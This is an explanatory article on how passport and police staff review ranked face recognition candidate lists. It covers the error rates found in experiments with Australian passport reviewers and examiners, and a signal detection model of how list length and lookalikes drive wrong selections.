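# Human selection errors when reviewing ranked face recognition candidate lists

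## How a face search produces a candidate list, and what the reviewer decides

Face search software searches a large collection of stored photographs for faces that resemble the one in a given photograph. Passport offices use it to catch people who apply under a second name, and police use it to identify people in surveillance video. In many of these systems, the software returns a candidate list of the few stored faces it scored as most similar, and a reviewer then decides which of them, if any, shows the person in the photograph.

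### From a passport application to a decision

Australia's passport office has run this kind of search since 2005 to find out whether an applicant already holds a passport in another name. *Management of ePassports*, a 2011–12 audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), describes the steps. An applicant hands in a form and a photograph, and staff scan the photograph. The scan is the probe image, meaning the photograph of the person whose identity is in question. The software compares it with a database of stored photographs of known people, which here come from earlier passport applications. The database now holds around 34.5 million images, according to the Australian Passport Office's *International Fraud Awareness Week* (2025). Staff run the check on renewals as well as first applications, according to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*.

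White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. In their version, the software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar. In the passport office, an officer decides whether any face on the list warrants a closer look. This officer is a reviewer, a person who checks candidate lists, usually quickly and with little training. White and colleagues put the workload at about 60 lists a day, and the face check is one of about 200 checks that ANAO counted in processing an application.

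If the reviewer thinks the applicant is on the list, the case goes to specialists in suspected fraud. They include examiners, who are trained to compare face images in detail and can take their time. If the reviewer sees no match and nothing else looks wrong, the office prints the passport and adds the new photograph to the database, where it can appear as a candidate in someone else's search.

### How the software scores and orders the faces

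The same face looks different in another light, at another angle or ten years later, so comparing two photographs pixel by pixel would work poorly. The software first reduces each face to a set of numbers, called a template. ANAO explained this in terms of measurements such as the distance between the eyes. In current software, the measurements are determined by a neural network, a program that developers train on many photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar numbers. The four networks that Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) used in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* each turn a 112-by-112-pixel face image into a list of 512 numbers.

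Comparing two faces then means comparing two lists of numbers. The result is the similarity score, the number the software computes for how alike two face images are. Bhatta and colleagues used a standard formula, cosine similarity. For two templates *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₅₁₂b₅₁₂) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a template is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If you picture each template as an arrow, the formula measures how closely the two arrows' directions match. The score is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if templates had two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would score 0.

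Other products use other formulas and scales, so a score cannot be interpreted without knowing which software produced it. In a 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), listed several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match on its scale. One from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, but that was not a match on its scale.

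The software scores the probe image against the stored images and sorts the results from highest to lowest. Some products use an index to avoid making every comparison. A candidate's place in this order is its rank, with rank 1 the highest. In Grother's worked example, the top eight scores are 3.142, 2.998, 1.626, 0.707, 0.330, 0.198, 0.074 and 0.016. The software only ranks the faces, and the ranking does not establish that the face at rank 1 belongs to the person in the probe image.

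### Lists of fixed length and lists with a minimum score

Someone must choose how much of that ranking the reviewer sees. A fixed-length list shows a set number of candidates regardless of their scores, so in Grother's example the reviewer sees all eight. A score-limited list shows only candidates above a minimum score, or threshold. With a threshold of 3.0, only one of the eight remains.

Suppose the face that scored 2.998 was the true match. The fixed-length list shows it in second place, where the reviewer may or may not spot it. The threshold removes it, so the reviewer sees only one candidate, who is the wrong person. A person can therefore be in the database but missing from the list. This can also happen with a short fixed-length list, if the true match ranks 9th and the list stops at 8.

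A fixed-length list has a different problem: it is always full, no matter who is in the probe image. When that person is not in the database, rank 1 goes to the stranger who scored highest. Bhatta and colleagues suspect that such strangers often rank first because of incidental similarities, such as expression, a beard or lighting.

Engineers have two error rates that make this exact. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2026), in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images*, give both for a database of *N* people, a list of *R* candidates and a threshold *T*:

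- The false positive identification rate, FPIR(*N*, *T*), is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return at least one candidate who passes the threshold.
- The false negative identification rate, FNIR(*N*, *R*, *T*), is the share of searches for people who are in the database in which the true match falls outside the top *R* or fails the threshold.

A fixed-length list has no effective threshold, so every search for an absent person returns candidates and the false positive rate is 100 per cent. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) state this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, a NIST benchmark report. Even a perfect algorithm would have the same rate, so the reviewer must do all the work of rejecting strangers.

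Putting a threshold on every search is a problem because a low score can mean either that the faces belong to different people or that they belong to one person in a poor or old photograph. In thousands of mugshot searches, Grother and colleagues found the true match at rank 1 with a score too low to pass an operational threshold. High scores are also ambiguous, since twins and other lookalikes produce them. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* that scores also shift with image quality and with the size and make-up of the database, so a threshold that suits clear portraits may be badly wrong for blurred video.

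Practice therefore depends on what the search is for and how many people are available to review the results. Police investigating a crime usually want a lead, even a weak one, so in Grother and colleagues' scheme they set the threshold at zero and a person reviews every list. An agency that screens large numbers of applications for duplicates would struggle to review every list, so in the same scheme it sets a high threshold and most of its lists are empty.

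It is less clear which approach Australian passport checks use. ANAO withheld some operational details because of the risk of fraud. Government documents quoted by Computerworld mention gallery results for every application, which sounds more like a list of fixed length. ANAO treated the settings as a trade-off between staff workload and the chance of detecting fraud.

### The five possible outcomes

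A match-present list contains another photograph of the person in the probe image, and a match-absent list does not. The reviewer, who isn't told which kind of list it is, can pick a face or answer "not here". Whether that answer is right depends on the kind of list.

| List | Reviewer's answer | Outcome | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-present | Picks the true match | Hit | Nobody, if later checks confirm it |
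| Match-present | "Not here" | Miss | Victims of the fraud or crime that goes undetected |
| Match-present | Picks a wrong face | Misidentification | The person picked, and the same victims as in a miss |
| Match-absent | Picks any face | False alarm | The person picked; in a passport check, also the honest applicant |
| Match-absent | "Not here" | Correct rejection | Nobody |

The rates of hits, misses and misidentifications add up to 100 per cent on match-present lists, as do the rates of false alarms and correct rejections on match-absent lists. White and colleagues could therefore report correct rejections and leave out false alarms, because either figure can be calculated from the other. A hit rate alone doesn't show how the remaining match-present lists divide between misses and misidentifications. Two reviewers may both find the true match on 60 per cent of these lists, yet on the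 rest one may answer "not here" while the other picks strangers.

That difference matters because in a misidentification the reviewer both picks someone who is not the person in the probe image and passes over that person's photograph. In a criminal case, this points the police at an innocent person and away from the one they want. In a passport check the damage may be smaller, since the applicant does have a second identity and the wrong pick still sends the file to people who might discover it. Misidentifications and false alarms together make up the wrong selections, in which the reviewer picks someone other than the person in the probe image.

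Pangelinan and colleagues call the stakes asymmetric because one kind of mistake loses a lead, while the other can at worst end in a wrongful arrest. In Porcha Woodruff's case, police searched with an image from surveillance video, and the software returned an old booking photo of her. A different photo of her then appeared in a lineup, and police wrongly arrested her. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) uses her case to argue that an error in the face search can carry over into an eyewitness's decision. The witness was supposed to be a separate check, but a search for similar faces tends to produce a suspect who resembles the culprit.

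Later checks also depend on how seriously people take them. Cuellar and colleagues cite a media investigation in which police officers treated search results as definitive, and one unverified candidate was described as a "100% match". They also cite the Innocence Project, which counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications involving face recognition.

An examiner who receives a flagged passport application can still overturn the reviewer's wrong selection. But when the reviewer misses a match, the application isn't flagged and no one compares the faces again, although some other check may catch the fraud.

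### How this differs from comparing one pair of photographs

Much everyday face recognition is one-to-one comparison. At an automated border gate, software compares the traveller's live image with the passport photograph, computes a single score and checks it against a threshold. This tests the traveller's claim to be the passport holder. A database search is a one-to-many comparison, in which there may be no claimed identity to test and the person may not be in the database.

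How strict a threshold is depends on the number of comparisons. A threshold that only one stranger in a million would pass, which is about the rate Grother quotes from Apple for unlocking a phone with Face ID, is very safe for a single pair. But in a search of all 34.5 million images in the Australian database, roughly 35 images of strangers would pass it on average.

The reviewer's task is also harder than comparing a pair of faces. With a pair, the answer is either "same" or "different", so a blind guess is right half the time. Eight candidates allow nine answers, including "not here", and a blind guess is right one time in nine. The wrong faces are also harder to reject because the software picked them out of millions as the closest to the probe image, whereas an impostor at a border has to use whatever passport he could get.

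Comparing a pair of faces is still hard. In UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, David White, the lead author of the passport study, describes the case of Steve Talley, whose estranged ex-wife identified him as the bank robber in security footage. An FBI facial examiner agreed with her, but both were wrong. Talley spent almost two months in maximum security detention, lost his job and was homeless for a time. The identifications White describes did not involve a face search.

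The ex-wife's mistake is unusual, because most people are very good at recognising faces they know well. Reviewers work with strangers' faces, which people match poorly even from clear photographs. People who match faces for a living are not necessarily better at it, and the passport experiments tested whether they are.

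## Error rates on lists from passport search software

White and colleagues ran two experiments on lists of eight candidates. The first measured how hard the task is by having untrained students work through 300 lists each. The second gave passport staff and untrained people a shorter version of the same test, to test whether people who do this work every day are better at it.

### How the researchers made the lists

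The photographs came from Australians who had agreed, when they applied for a passport, to let researchers use them. White and colleagues began with 20,000 people who had at least one earlier application photograph on file. They removed 5,810 who wore glasses or had their mouths open. From the rest they drew 408 children (aged 6 to 13), 408 adolescents and young adults (14 to 22), and 408 adults (40 to 47).

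Each person's application photograph served as a probe image. A commercial program, Cognitec's DBScan, compared it with more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar strangers, who made up a match-absent list. For a match-present list, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with the photograph from the person's previous application. They also shuffled the candidates so that a face's position on the screen did not indicate its score. Half the lists contained the true match, a far larger share than in real passport work.

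Each adult's two photographs were taken 9.7 years apart on average, compared with a little over six years for children and adolescents. Australian passports last up to ten years for adults but five for minors, which accounts for the difference.

### Students scored below 50 per cent

Forty-two students started the first experiment and 36 finished within the hour allowed. They had six practice lists, received no feedback, and could look at each list for as long as they liked. Sessions lasted 50 minutes on average, or about ten seconds a list.

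The students answered correctly on 45.1 per cent of the lists for adults, 41.1 per cent for adolescents and 39.0 per cent for children. These scores are much better than the one in nine expected from random guessing. But half the lists had no match, so a student who answered "not here" all 300 times would have scored 50 per cent. All three averages are below that, by more than the variation between students would explain.

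The students' effort was still useful, because someone who always answers "not here" never finds a match. Percentage correct counts a hit and a correct rejection equally, so a useless strategy can score higher than a useful one. The percentage also doesn't distinguish between overlooking matches and picking strangers.

Children were harder to match than adults, even though their two photographs were taken closer together. On average, the children were four and ten in their photographs and the adults were 34 and 43, and a face changes far more over the first interval. Hits fell from adults to adolescents and again to children. Students made more misses and misidentifications with children than with adults, but with adolescents only misidentifications increased.

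Reviewers correctly rejected match-absent lists at similar rates for children and adults, and at a slightly lower rate for adolescents. White and colleagues took this as evidence that growth was the cause. A match-absent list contains no earlier photograph of the person, so changes in that person's face can't affect the result.

### Reviewers did no better than untrained people

For the second experiment, White and colleagues recruited 24 reviewers and seven examiners from the passport office, along with 48 untrained students and members of the public. The staff took the test during a normal working day, so the researchers cut it to 180 lists. All participants had a limit of 18 seconds per list, after which they had to answer. The lists again covered children, adolescents and adults in equal numbers.

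Reviewers were right on 48.1 per cent of the lists and untrained people on 47.6 per cent. The reviewers had worked at the passport office for 8.2 years on average and checked lists as part of their daily work. Judging by the spread of scores, the true difference between the two groups could be seven or eight points in either direction, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from the job but not a small one. The reviewers were about 19 years older on average than the untrained group, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of practice from any effect of age.

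Examiners were right on 69.1 per cent of the lists, 21 percentage points more than reviewers. A 2015 press release from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), *Expert passport officers better at detecting fraud using face recognition technology*, gives the advantage as 20 per cent, but the difference is in percentage points. In relative terms, examiners gave about 45 per cent more right answers than untrained people. *Evaluating Face Identification Expertise*, a 2020 workshop report by White, Towler and colleagues, gives the examiners' error rate as one in four and concludes that specialist staff double the accuracy of the system. Their error rate was 31 per cent, closer to one in three, and they were 1.4 times as accurate as reviewers.

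The time limit may have held examiners back, because 18 seconds for eight candidates leaves little more than two seconds for each. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) draws on an earlier test in which examiners were no better than students at comparing pairs of faces when they saw each pair for two seconds, and did better only when they had 30 seconds. In a separate proficiency test with no such limit, examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on 20 pairs. An examiner working on a suspected fraud can take that sort of care, so 69.1 per cent probably underestimates what these seven people achieve in their ordinary work.

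Nobody knows why the examiners were better than the reviewers. White and colleagues considered natural ability, training, and discussing cases with other specialists, which gives examiners feedback that could improve their judgement. The passport office had no formal selection test for either job at the time, but people who believed they were good at comparing faces may have been more likely to stay on as examiners. According to the press release, the research led the office to start recruiting staff with a natural talent for faces.

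### Most errors were wrong selections

White and colleagues plotted the rates of hits, misses, misidentifications and correct rejections in bar charts, and gave the differences between groups in the text. Two other figures they printed make it possible to estimate the hit and false alarm rates. One is overall accuracy. The other is the criterion, a measure of how readily people pick a face instead of answering "not here". The standard formula is:

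criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A negative criterion means people lean towards picking someone. If the criterion is zero, the hit rate equals the correct rejection rate.

Take the reviewers, whose average criterion was −0.03. Their test had equal numbers of match-present and match-absent lists, so their hit rate and correct rejection rate must add up to twice their overall accuracy, or 96.2 per cent. The rates that fit both figures are about 49 per cent hits and 47 per cent correct rejections. The false alarm rate is then 53 per cent. The same calculation for the other groups gives these estimates:

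| Group | Overall accuracy | Criterion | Estimated hit rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 47.6% | −0.09 | 51% | 56% |
| Reviewers | 48.1% | −0.03 | 49% | 53% |
| Examiners | 69.1% | 0.06 | 67% | 29% |

The estimates are approximate because the average of individual people's criteria can differ from the criterion calculated from their average rates. However, the estimates agree with the differences White and colleagues reported. Examiners' hit rate was 18 percentage points higher than reviewers', and their error rate on match-absent lists was 25 points lower.

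When the person in the probe image was not on the list, reviewers picked somebody about half the time. The software had chosen lookalikes, which White and colleagues thought were easier to mistake for the right person than the faces in earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, from 1999, people made errors on 30 per cent of arrays of ten faces, but researchers had assembled the arrays from a much smaller collection, and the matching photographs were taken only minutes apart.

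On match-present lists, examiners' hit rate was 18 percentage points higher than the other groups' and their misidentification rate was 20 points lower, which implies a miss rate about two points higher. The miss rates were not reliably different, but with only seven examiners, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference.

Greater caution alone would not produce this pattern. A reviewer who became more cautious would make fewer misidentifications, but also fewer hits and more misses. Examiners made more hits, and their criterion did not differ reliably from anyone else's. White and colleagues suggested that examiners are especially good at spotting differences between faces. This would help them rule out lookalikes and, on a match-present list, leave the true match as the only plausible candidate. It would help less if a reviewer failed to see the resemblance between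 two photographs of the same person taken ten years apart.

David White later wrote in his article for UNSW, citing the 2015 study, that the average person errs on one in every two lists and "chooses the wrong person 40% of the time". The 40 per cent figure does not appear in the study's text, so it presumably comes from the charts or the underlying data. White did not specify which lists it covers.

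The 40 per cent figure is unlikely to be the false alarm rate. If untrained people had raised false alarms on only 40 per cent of match-absent lists, an overall accuracy of 47.6 per cent would require a hit rate of just 35 per cent. Those rates would mean a clear bias towards answering "not here", but the measured criterion showed a slight bias the other way.

The most natural reading is that 40 per cent of all lists ended in a wrong selection. An untrained person reviewing 100 lists would then make about 52 errors, 40 of them wrong selections and 12 of them misses. The 40 per cent could instead refer to misidentifications on match-present lists, which would mean about 48 wrong selections and four or five misses. Both readings fit the estimates in the table, and in both, wrong selections greatly outnumber misses.

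In this test, an untrained person found about 26 true matches in 100 lists. If they also picked the wrong person 40 times, about six in ten of their selections were wrong. With 48 wrong selections, the proportion is close to two in three.

*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, written evidence from White, Towler and colleagues to the UK Parliament in 2021, describes the probability of selecting an innocent person as alarmingly high. It bases this claim on the 50 per cent error rate, but that rate doesn't establish the claim, because someone who always answers "not here" would have the same error rate and never select anyone. The false alarm and misidentification rates do support the conclusion.

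### Individual accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 per cent

The least accurate member of the passport staff was right on 20 per cent of the lists and the most accurate on 85 per cent. White and colleagues plotted reviewers and examiners together to protect their anonymity, so the chart does not show which scores belong to which job.

A score of 20 per cent is well below the 50 per cent earned by never picking anyone. Someone who scores 20 per cent has a hit rate and correct rejection rate that add up to only 40 per cent. Even if every right answer was a correct rejection, that person must have raised a false alarm on at least 60 per cent of the match-absent lists. In daily work, they would send many honest applicants' files to the specialists.

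Length of service did not predict accuracy. White and colleagues calculated the correlation between staff's rankings by accuracy and by time employed at the passport office. A value of 1 would mean that longer-serving staff were always more accurate. The correlation was −0.25 for the 24 reviewers, whose service ranged from two months to 26 years, and was not statistically significant. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of −0.6 to 0.2, so a strong benefit from long service is unlikely. The correlation for examiners was 0.00, but this is weak evidence because there were only seven of them.

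Time employed is only a rough measure of experience with candidate lists. The passport office introduced face searches in 2005, so a reviewer with 26 years' service had spent most of that time on other work. Still, the most experienced reviewers had years of practice with the lists. A lack of feedback may help explain the result, since nobody normally rechecks a missed match and reviewers may rarely have learned whether they were right. White and colleagues cited other experiments in which feedback on each decision improved people's face matching.

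### Does human review halve the accuracy of the system?

Benchmark tests of face search software measure how often the true match appears near the top of the results. In a NIST test that searched 1.6 million police mugshots, the program used in the passport experiments returned the match in the top eight about 90 per cent of the time. Because people reviewing the lists err on about half of them, White and colleagues proposed halving the benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the whole system, which in this case gives 45 per cent.

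The calculation combines two different kinds of figure. The benchmark score applies only to searches for people who are in the database. The 50 per cent error rate covers match-absent lists as well, where there is nothing to find. To estimate how often the system finds a match that exists, the software's score needs to be multiplied by the reviewers' hit rate:

chance of finding the match = chance that the software lists it × hit rate

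With the estimated hit rate of 49 per cent, the system would find 0.90 × 0.49, or 44 per cent, of matches. Halving the benchmark gives almost the same result, 45 per cent, but only because the reviewers had similar rates of hits and correct rejections. Another group could have the same overall score of 48.1 per cent with a hit rate of 10 per cent and a correct rejection rate of 86 per cent, and their system would find 9 per cent of matches. With the same overall score but a hit rate of 80 per cent, the system would find 72 per cent. Halving the benchmark would give 45 per cent in both cases.

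The hit rate may also understate how often reviewers find the matches that reach them in practice. Each match-present list included the earlier photograph whatever its similarity score, but some of those photographs might have ranked 50th or 5,000th in a real search, where no reviewer would have seen them. They may have been the hardest for people to recognise, since a change in appearance that lowers the software's score can mislead a person too.

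If 10 per cent of the inserted photographs would not have made a real list, in line with the benchmark, the whole system would find between 39 and 49 per cent of matches. It would find 49 per cent if reviewers missed all of those photographs, because all of their hits would then have come from photographs that would have made a real list. It would find only 39 per cent if reviewers found every one of them. The first case is more plausible, so the true figure is probably somewhat above 44 per cent. The benchmark's 90 per cent is itself an approximation here, because it comes from mugshots of adults, while two-thirds of the passport lists were for children, adolescents and young adults.

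In passport work, the hit rate also understates how many fraudulent applicants reviewers flag, because a misidentification sends the applicant's file to a specialist too. If misidentifications occur on about a quarter of match-present lists, as the most natural reading of White's 40 per cent implies, reviewers would flag about three-quarters of the fraudulent applicants whose earlier photographs were listed. In some of those cases, detecting the fraud would then depend on the specialist noticing that the reviewer had picked the wrong face.

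Halving the benchmark score also doesn't account for false alarms, which reviewers raised on about half the lists that contained no match. An agency could have an excellent benchmark score and still forward the wrong person's name in half of its searches for people who aren't in its database.

The software has improved a great deal since these experiments. NIST later found that, with good portraits, the best algorithms failed to rank the true match first in about 0.1 per cent of searches among 12 million people. For his 2026 talk, Grother added his own portrait from 2004 to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. They ranked the portrait first for photographs including one taken in full profile and another taken 17 years later.

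With software of this quality and good photographs, close to 100 per cent of matches reach the list, and nearly all missed matches are missed during the review. However, the share that reviewers find may no longer be 49 per cent, because a better algorithm also chooses different strangers for the remaining places, and the 2015 experiments did not test how people would cope with them.

### Later versions of the test

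Two of the 2015 researchers, Richard Kemp and David White, later revised the task with other colleagues for a study of how to choose staff, *Improving face identification with specialist teams* (Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues, 2018). In that study, 114 students reviewed 80 four-candidate lists, half of them match-present. The students compared the probe image with one candidate at a time and rated each pair on a five-point scale from certain non-match to certain match. They then saw all four candidates together and could change their ratings. A week later they took the test again with different faces.

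In the second session the students were right on 70.5 per cent of the lists, close to the examiners' score in 2015. Their hit rate was 74.5 per cent and their false alarm rate was 20.8 per cent. Those two rates would give an overall accuracy of 76.9 per cent, so the figures were apparently calculated with different scoring rules. The paper describes one rule that counts a rating of "unsure" as a match and another that counts it as a non-match.

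By any of these figures, the students did much better than those in the original experiments, even though the photographs were taken an average of 9.6 years apart. But Balsdon and colleagues had also halved the length of the lists, doubled the width and height of the photographs on the screen, and required the students to consider every candidate separately before answering. Any of these changes could have helped, and the study did not include the old format for comparison.

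Students' scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.60, which means much of the earlier range of 20 to 85 per cent reflected stable differences between people and not just luck with a particular set of faces. Standard tests of face matching and face memory predicted second-session scores less well than first-session scores did, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.41.

That limited what an employer could gain from using such tests. Balsdon and colleagues selected the students whose average score across the two standard tests and the list task in the first session was at least one standard deviation above the mean. A week later, this group was right on 77.9 per cent of the lists, about seven points more than the students as a whole. Their hit rate was less than four points higher, at 78.1 per cent, while their false alarm rate was 13.1 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for all students. As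 with the passport examiners, much of the advantage came from picking fewer strangers.

Selecting only people at the very top of the ability range appears to improve accuracy more. Towler and colleagues gave the original test, with 180 lists of eight and an 18-second limit, to super-recognisers, people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. The seven in their laboratory study had volunteered because they believed they had this ability, and had scored at least 95 per cent on a standard matching test. They averaged 76 per cent on the candidate lists. Towler and colleagues compared this with 46 per cent for students and 69 per cent for examiners. Both comparison figures come from the 2015 data, so they do not confirm the original result. The gap between super-recognisers and examiners was too small to be statistically reliable in groups of this size.

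People with similar overall scores may also make different kinds of error. In the proficiency test, which used pairs of faces, a larger group of super-recognisers leaned towards answering "same person". In nearly a third of their errors, they confidently declared two different people to be the same, which none of the 16 examiners did. If super-recognisers approach candidate lists in the same way, they would find more true matches than examiners but also pick more strangers.

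## A mathematical model of choosing a face from a list

A reviewer who mistakes a lookalike for the right person 9 per cent of the time will pick a stranger from more than half of match-absent lists of eight, because the probability of rejecting all eight faces is 0.91^8, or 0.47. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain impressions, extends this reasoning to lists that contain the true match. It can be used to calculate the rate of every kind of error from the length of the list, how well the reviewer can tell the match from strangers, and how much resemblance the reviewer requires before picking a face.

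Psychologists developed the version for lists largely to study eyewitness line-ups, in which a witness looks for a culprit among a suspect and several people known to be innocent. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* (Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 2006 report by Duncan that treats the task as deciding whether the person is present and, if so, which one it is.

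### The rule and its formulas

In the model, the reviewer forms an impression of how closely each of *n* candidates resembles the probe image. The strength of each impression is a number that does not depend on the software's similarity score. The reviewer picks the candidate with the highest strength if that strength exceeds a cut-off *c*, and otherwise answers "not here".

The same reviewer finds some strangers more convincing than others, so strengths vary. Strengths for non-matches follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the strength for the true match follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation and a mean of *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). A larger *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling the match from strangers.

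Write Φ(*x*) for the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *x*. One non-match stays below the cut-off with probability Φ(*c*). If the impressions are independent, all *n* non-matches on a match-absent list stay below it with probability Φ(*c*)^*n*, which is the correct rejection rate. Therefore:

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(*c*)^*n*

A miss requires the true match and all *n* − 1 non-matches to stay below the cut-off. The match does so with probability Φ(*c* − *d′*), because its curve sits *d′* higher:

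miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*) × Φ(*c*)^(*n*−1)

For a hit, the match must pass the cut-off and also beat every non-match. If its strength is *x*, the others all fall below it with probability Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1). Adding up over every value of *x* above the cut-off gives an integral, in which φ is the height of the standard bell curve:

hit rate = ∫ φ(*x* − *d′*) × Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*, from *x* = *c* to infinity

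The misidentification rate is 1 minus the sum of the hit rate and the miss rate. *sdtlu* (Cohen, Starns and Rotello, 2020) provides equivalent formulas for line-ups and software that fits them to data.

### The same reviewer with a longer list

For a reviewer with a cut-off of 2 and a *d′* of 2.5, a single stranger passes the cut-off 2.3 per cent of the time, because Φ(2) is 0.977. At least one stranger passes on 17 per cent of lists with eight strangers and on 90 per cent of lists with 100.

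| Candidates | Cut-off | False alarms | Hits | Misidentifications | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 17% | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 90% | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 17% | 33% | 13% | 55% |

(Rows may not add to exactly 100 per cent because of rounding.)

These changes come from the strongest non-match on the list, not from tiredness or carelessness, since the reviewer's *d′* is the same in every row. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, calculated that the strongest of five non-matches has an average strength of 1.16, and that this average rises as the list grows. Among 99 non-matches it is about 2.5, the same as the average true match, so the true match is the strongest face on the list only about half the time.

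If the cut-off stays at 2, misses become rare on the long list because some candidate nearly always passes the cut-off. Anyone who judged the review by misses alone would think it had improved.

With 100 candidates, the reviewer can bring false alarms back to 17 per cent by raising the cut-off to about 2.9, but the true match then passes only 34 per cent of the time, down from 69 per cent. The hit rate is slightly lower, at 33 per cent, because a stranger's face sometimes scores higher than a true match that has passed.

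### When the strangers look more like the probe image

Better lookalikes raise the average strength of the strangers without adding any candidates. Suppose that average rises from 0 to 0.5, while the cut-off and the true match stay where they were. Each stranger now needs to be only 1.5 standard deviations above average to pass, so the false alarm rate for eight candidates becomes 1 − Φ(1.5)^8, or 42 per cent. A list of 24 of the original strangers would produce the same rate.

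On match-present lists, hits fall from 67 to 62 per cent and misidentifications rise from 7 to 19 per cent. Misses fall from 26 to 19 per cent because a stranger's face now passes the cut-off on some lists that the reviewer would previously have rejected. To restore the old false alarm rate, the reviewer would have to raise the cut-off to 2.5, and the true match would then pass only half the time.

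A shift of this size is realistic. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained people compared single pairs of faces. Their *d′* was 1.81 for the least similar strangers and 1.24 for the most similar, a difference of 0.57. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2.5 is therefore unusually capable.

### Applying the model to the passport reviewers

The formulas also work backwards. Yang and colleagues show that the correct rejection rate alone determines the cut-off:

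*c* = Φ⁻¹(correct rejection rate^(1/*n*))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the same conversion as z in the formula for the criterion. The miss rate would then give *d′*, though for the passport test the hit rates estimated earlier can replace it. The model then divides the remaining match-present lists between misidentifications and misses.

| Group | Cut-off | *d′* | Misidentifications | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
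| Untrained people | 1.3 | 1.6 | 30% | 19% |
| Reviewers | 1.3 | 1.6 | 29% | 22% |
| Examiners | 1.7 | 2.3 | 12% | 21% |

This division was not used in the calculation, so it provides a modest check on the model. In the model, examiners' misidentification rate is about 18 percentage points lower than the other groups', and their miss rate is about the same. These results are close to the differences of 20 and two points in the passport results. The model also gives 43 wrong selections per 100 lists for untrained people, which is close to David White's figure of 40 per cent if he was referring to all lists.

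The examiners' higher cut-off has two possible explanations. They may have required a closer resemblance before picking anyone. Or strangers may have looked less convincing to them as matches, which would also raise the measured cut-off because the scale starts at the average non-match. The second explanation fits White and colleagues' suggestion that examiners are especially good at spotting differences between faces.

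### Relative choice and stopping at the first plausible face

A reviewer might instead use relative choice, picking the best match on the list without asking whether it is good enough. The idea comes from the psychologist Gary Wells, who in 1984 distinguished relative from absolute judgements by eyewitnesses. He thought relative judgement was dangerous because some face is always the closest match, even when the culprit is absent. In the standard model, the reviewer also compares candidates to find the strongest, but whether they pick that candidate depends only on its own strength.

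Alternatively, the reviewer may go through the candidates one at a time and stop at the first plausible face, meaning the first to pass the cut-off. Some police forces build this rule into their line-ups by showing faces one by one and ending the procedure when the witness says yes. For a true match in the *j*th place, Cohen and colleagues give:

hit rate = [1 − Φ(*c* − *d′*)] × Φ(*c*)^(*j*−1)

The reviewer must accept the match on reaching it, and must already have rejected everyone before it. With eight candidates in random order, a cut-off of 2 and a *d′* of 2.5, the rules compare as follows:

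| Rule | False alarms | Hits | Misidentifications | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best face above the cut-off | 17% | 67% | 7% | 26% |
| Relative choice | 100% | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| First plausible face | 17% | 64% | 10% | 26% |

Pure relative choice is easy to rule out because it never produces the answer "not here", which passport reviewers gave on about 47 per cent of match-absent lists. A milder version, which Yang and colleagues call the DIFF rule, is harder to rule out. Under this rule, people pick the best-matching face only if it beats the next best by a sufficient margin.

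Varying the list length can test the DIFF rule. The gap between the two strongest candidates averages 0.57 among eight strangers but only 0.36 among 100, because a longer list usually has several strong candidates close together. Someone who requires a fixed margin should therefore raise fewer false alarms on longer match-absent lists, whereas the standard model predicts more. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* cites an experiment in which longer candidate lists led to more false alarms, which is evidence against a fixed margin.

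The standard rule and stopping at the first plausible face produce the same rates of false alarms and misses, because under both the reviewer answers "not here" only when every candidate falls below the cut-off. The rules differ in which candidate the reviewer picks when several pass. A reviewer who stops early may never see the true match, so the hit rate should fall as the match appears later in the viewing order. In the example it falls from 69 per cent when the match is in first place to 59 per cent in eighth, and on a list of 100 it would fall to 7 per cent in last place. Under the standard rule, the hit rate is the same in every place.

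This kind of test would need shuffled candidates. In a list ranked from highest similarity score to lowest, the early faces are also the closest lookalikes, so even a reviewer who examined every face would pick them more often. The experimenter would also need to know the order in which people looked at the faces. Even then, a decline might have another cause, since reviewers may change their cut-off as they go. *Toward a more comprehensive modeling of sequential lineups* (Kellen and McAdoo, 2022) describes how a witness who has just rejected a strong face could become stricter with the faces that follow.

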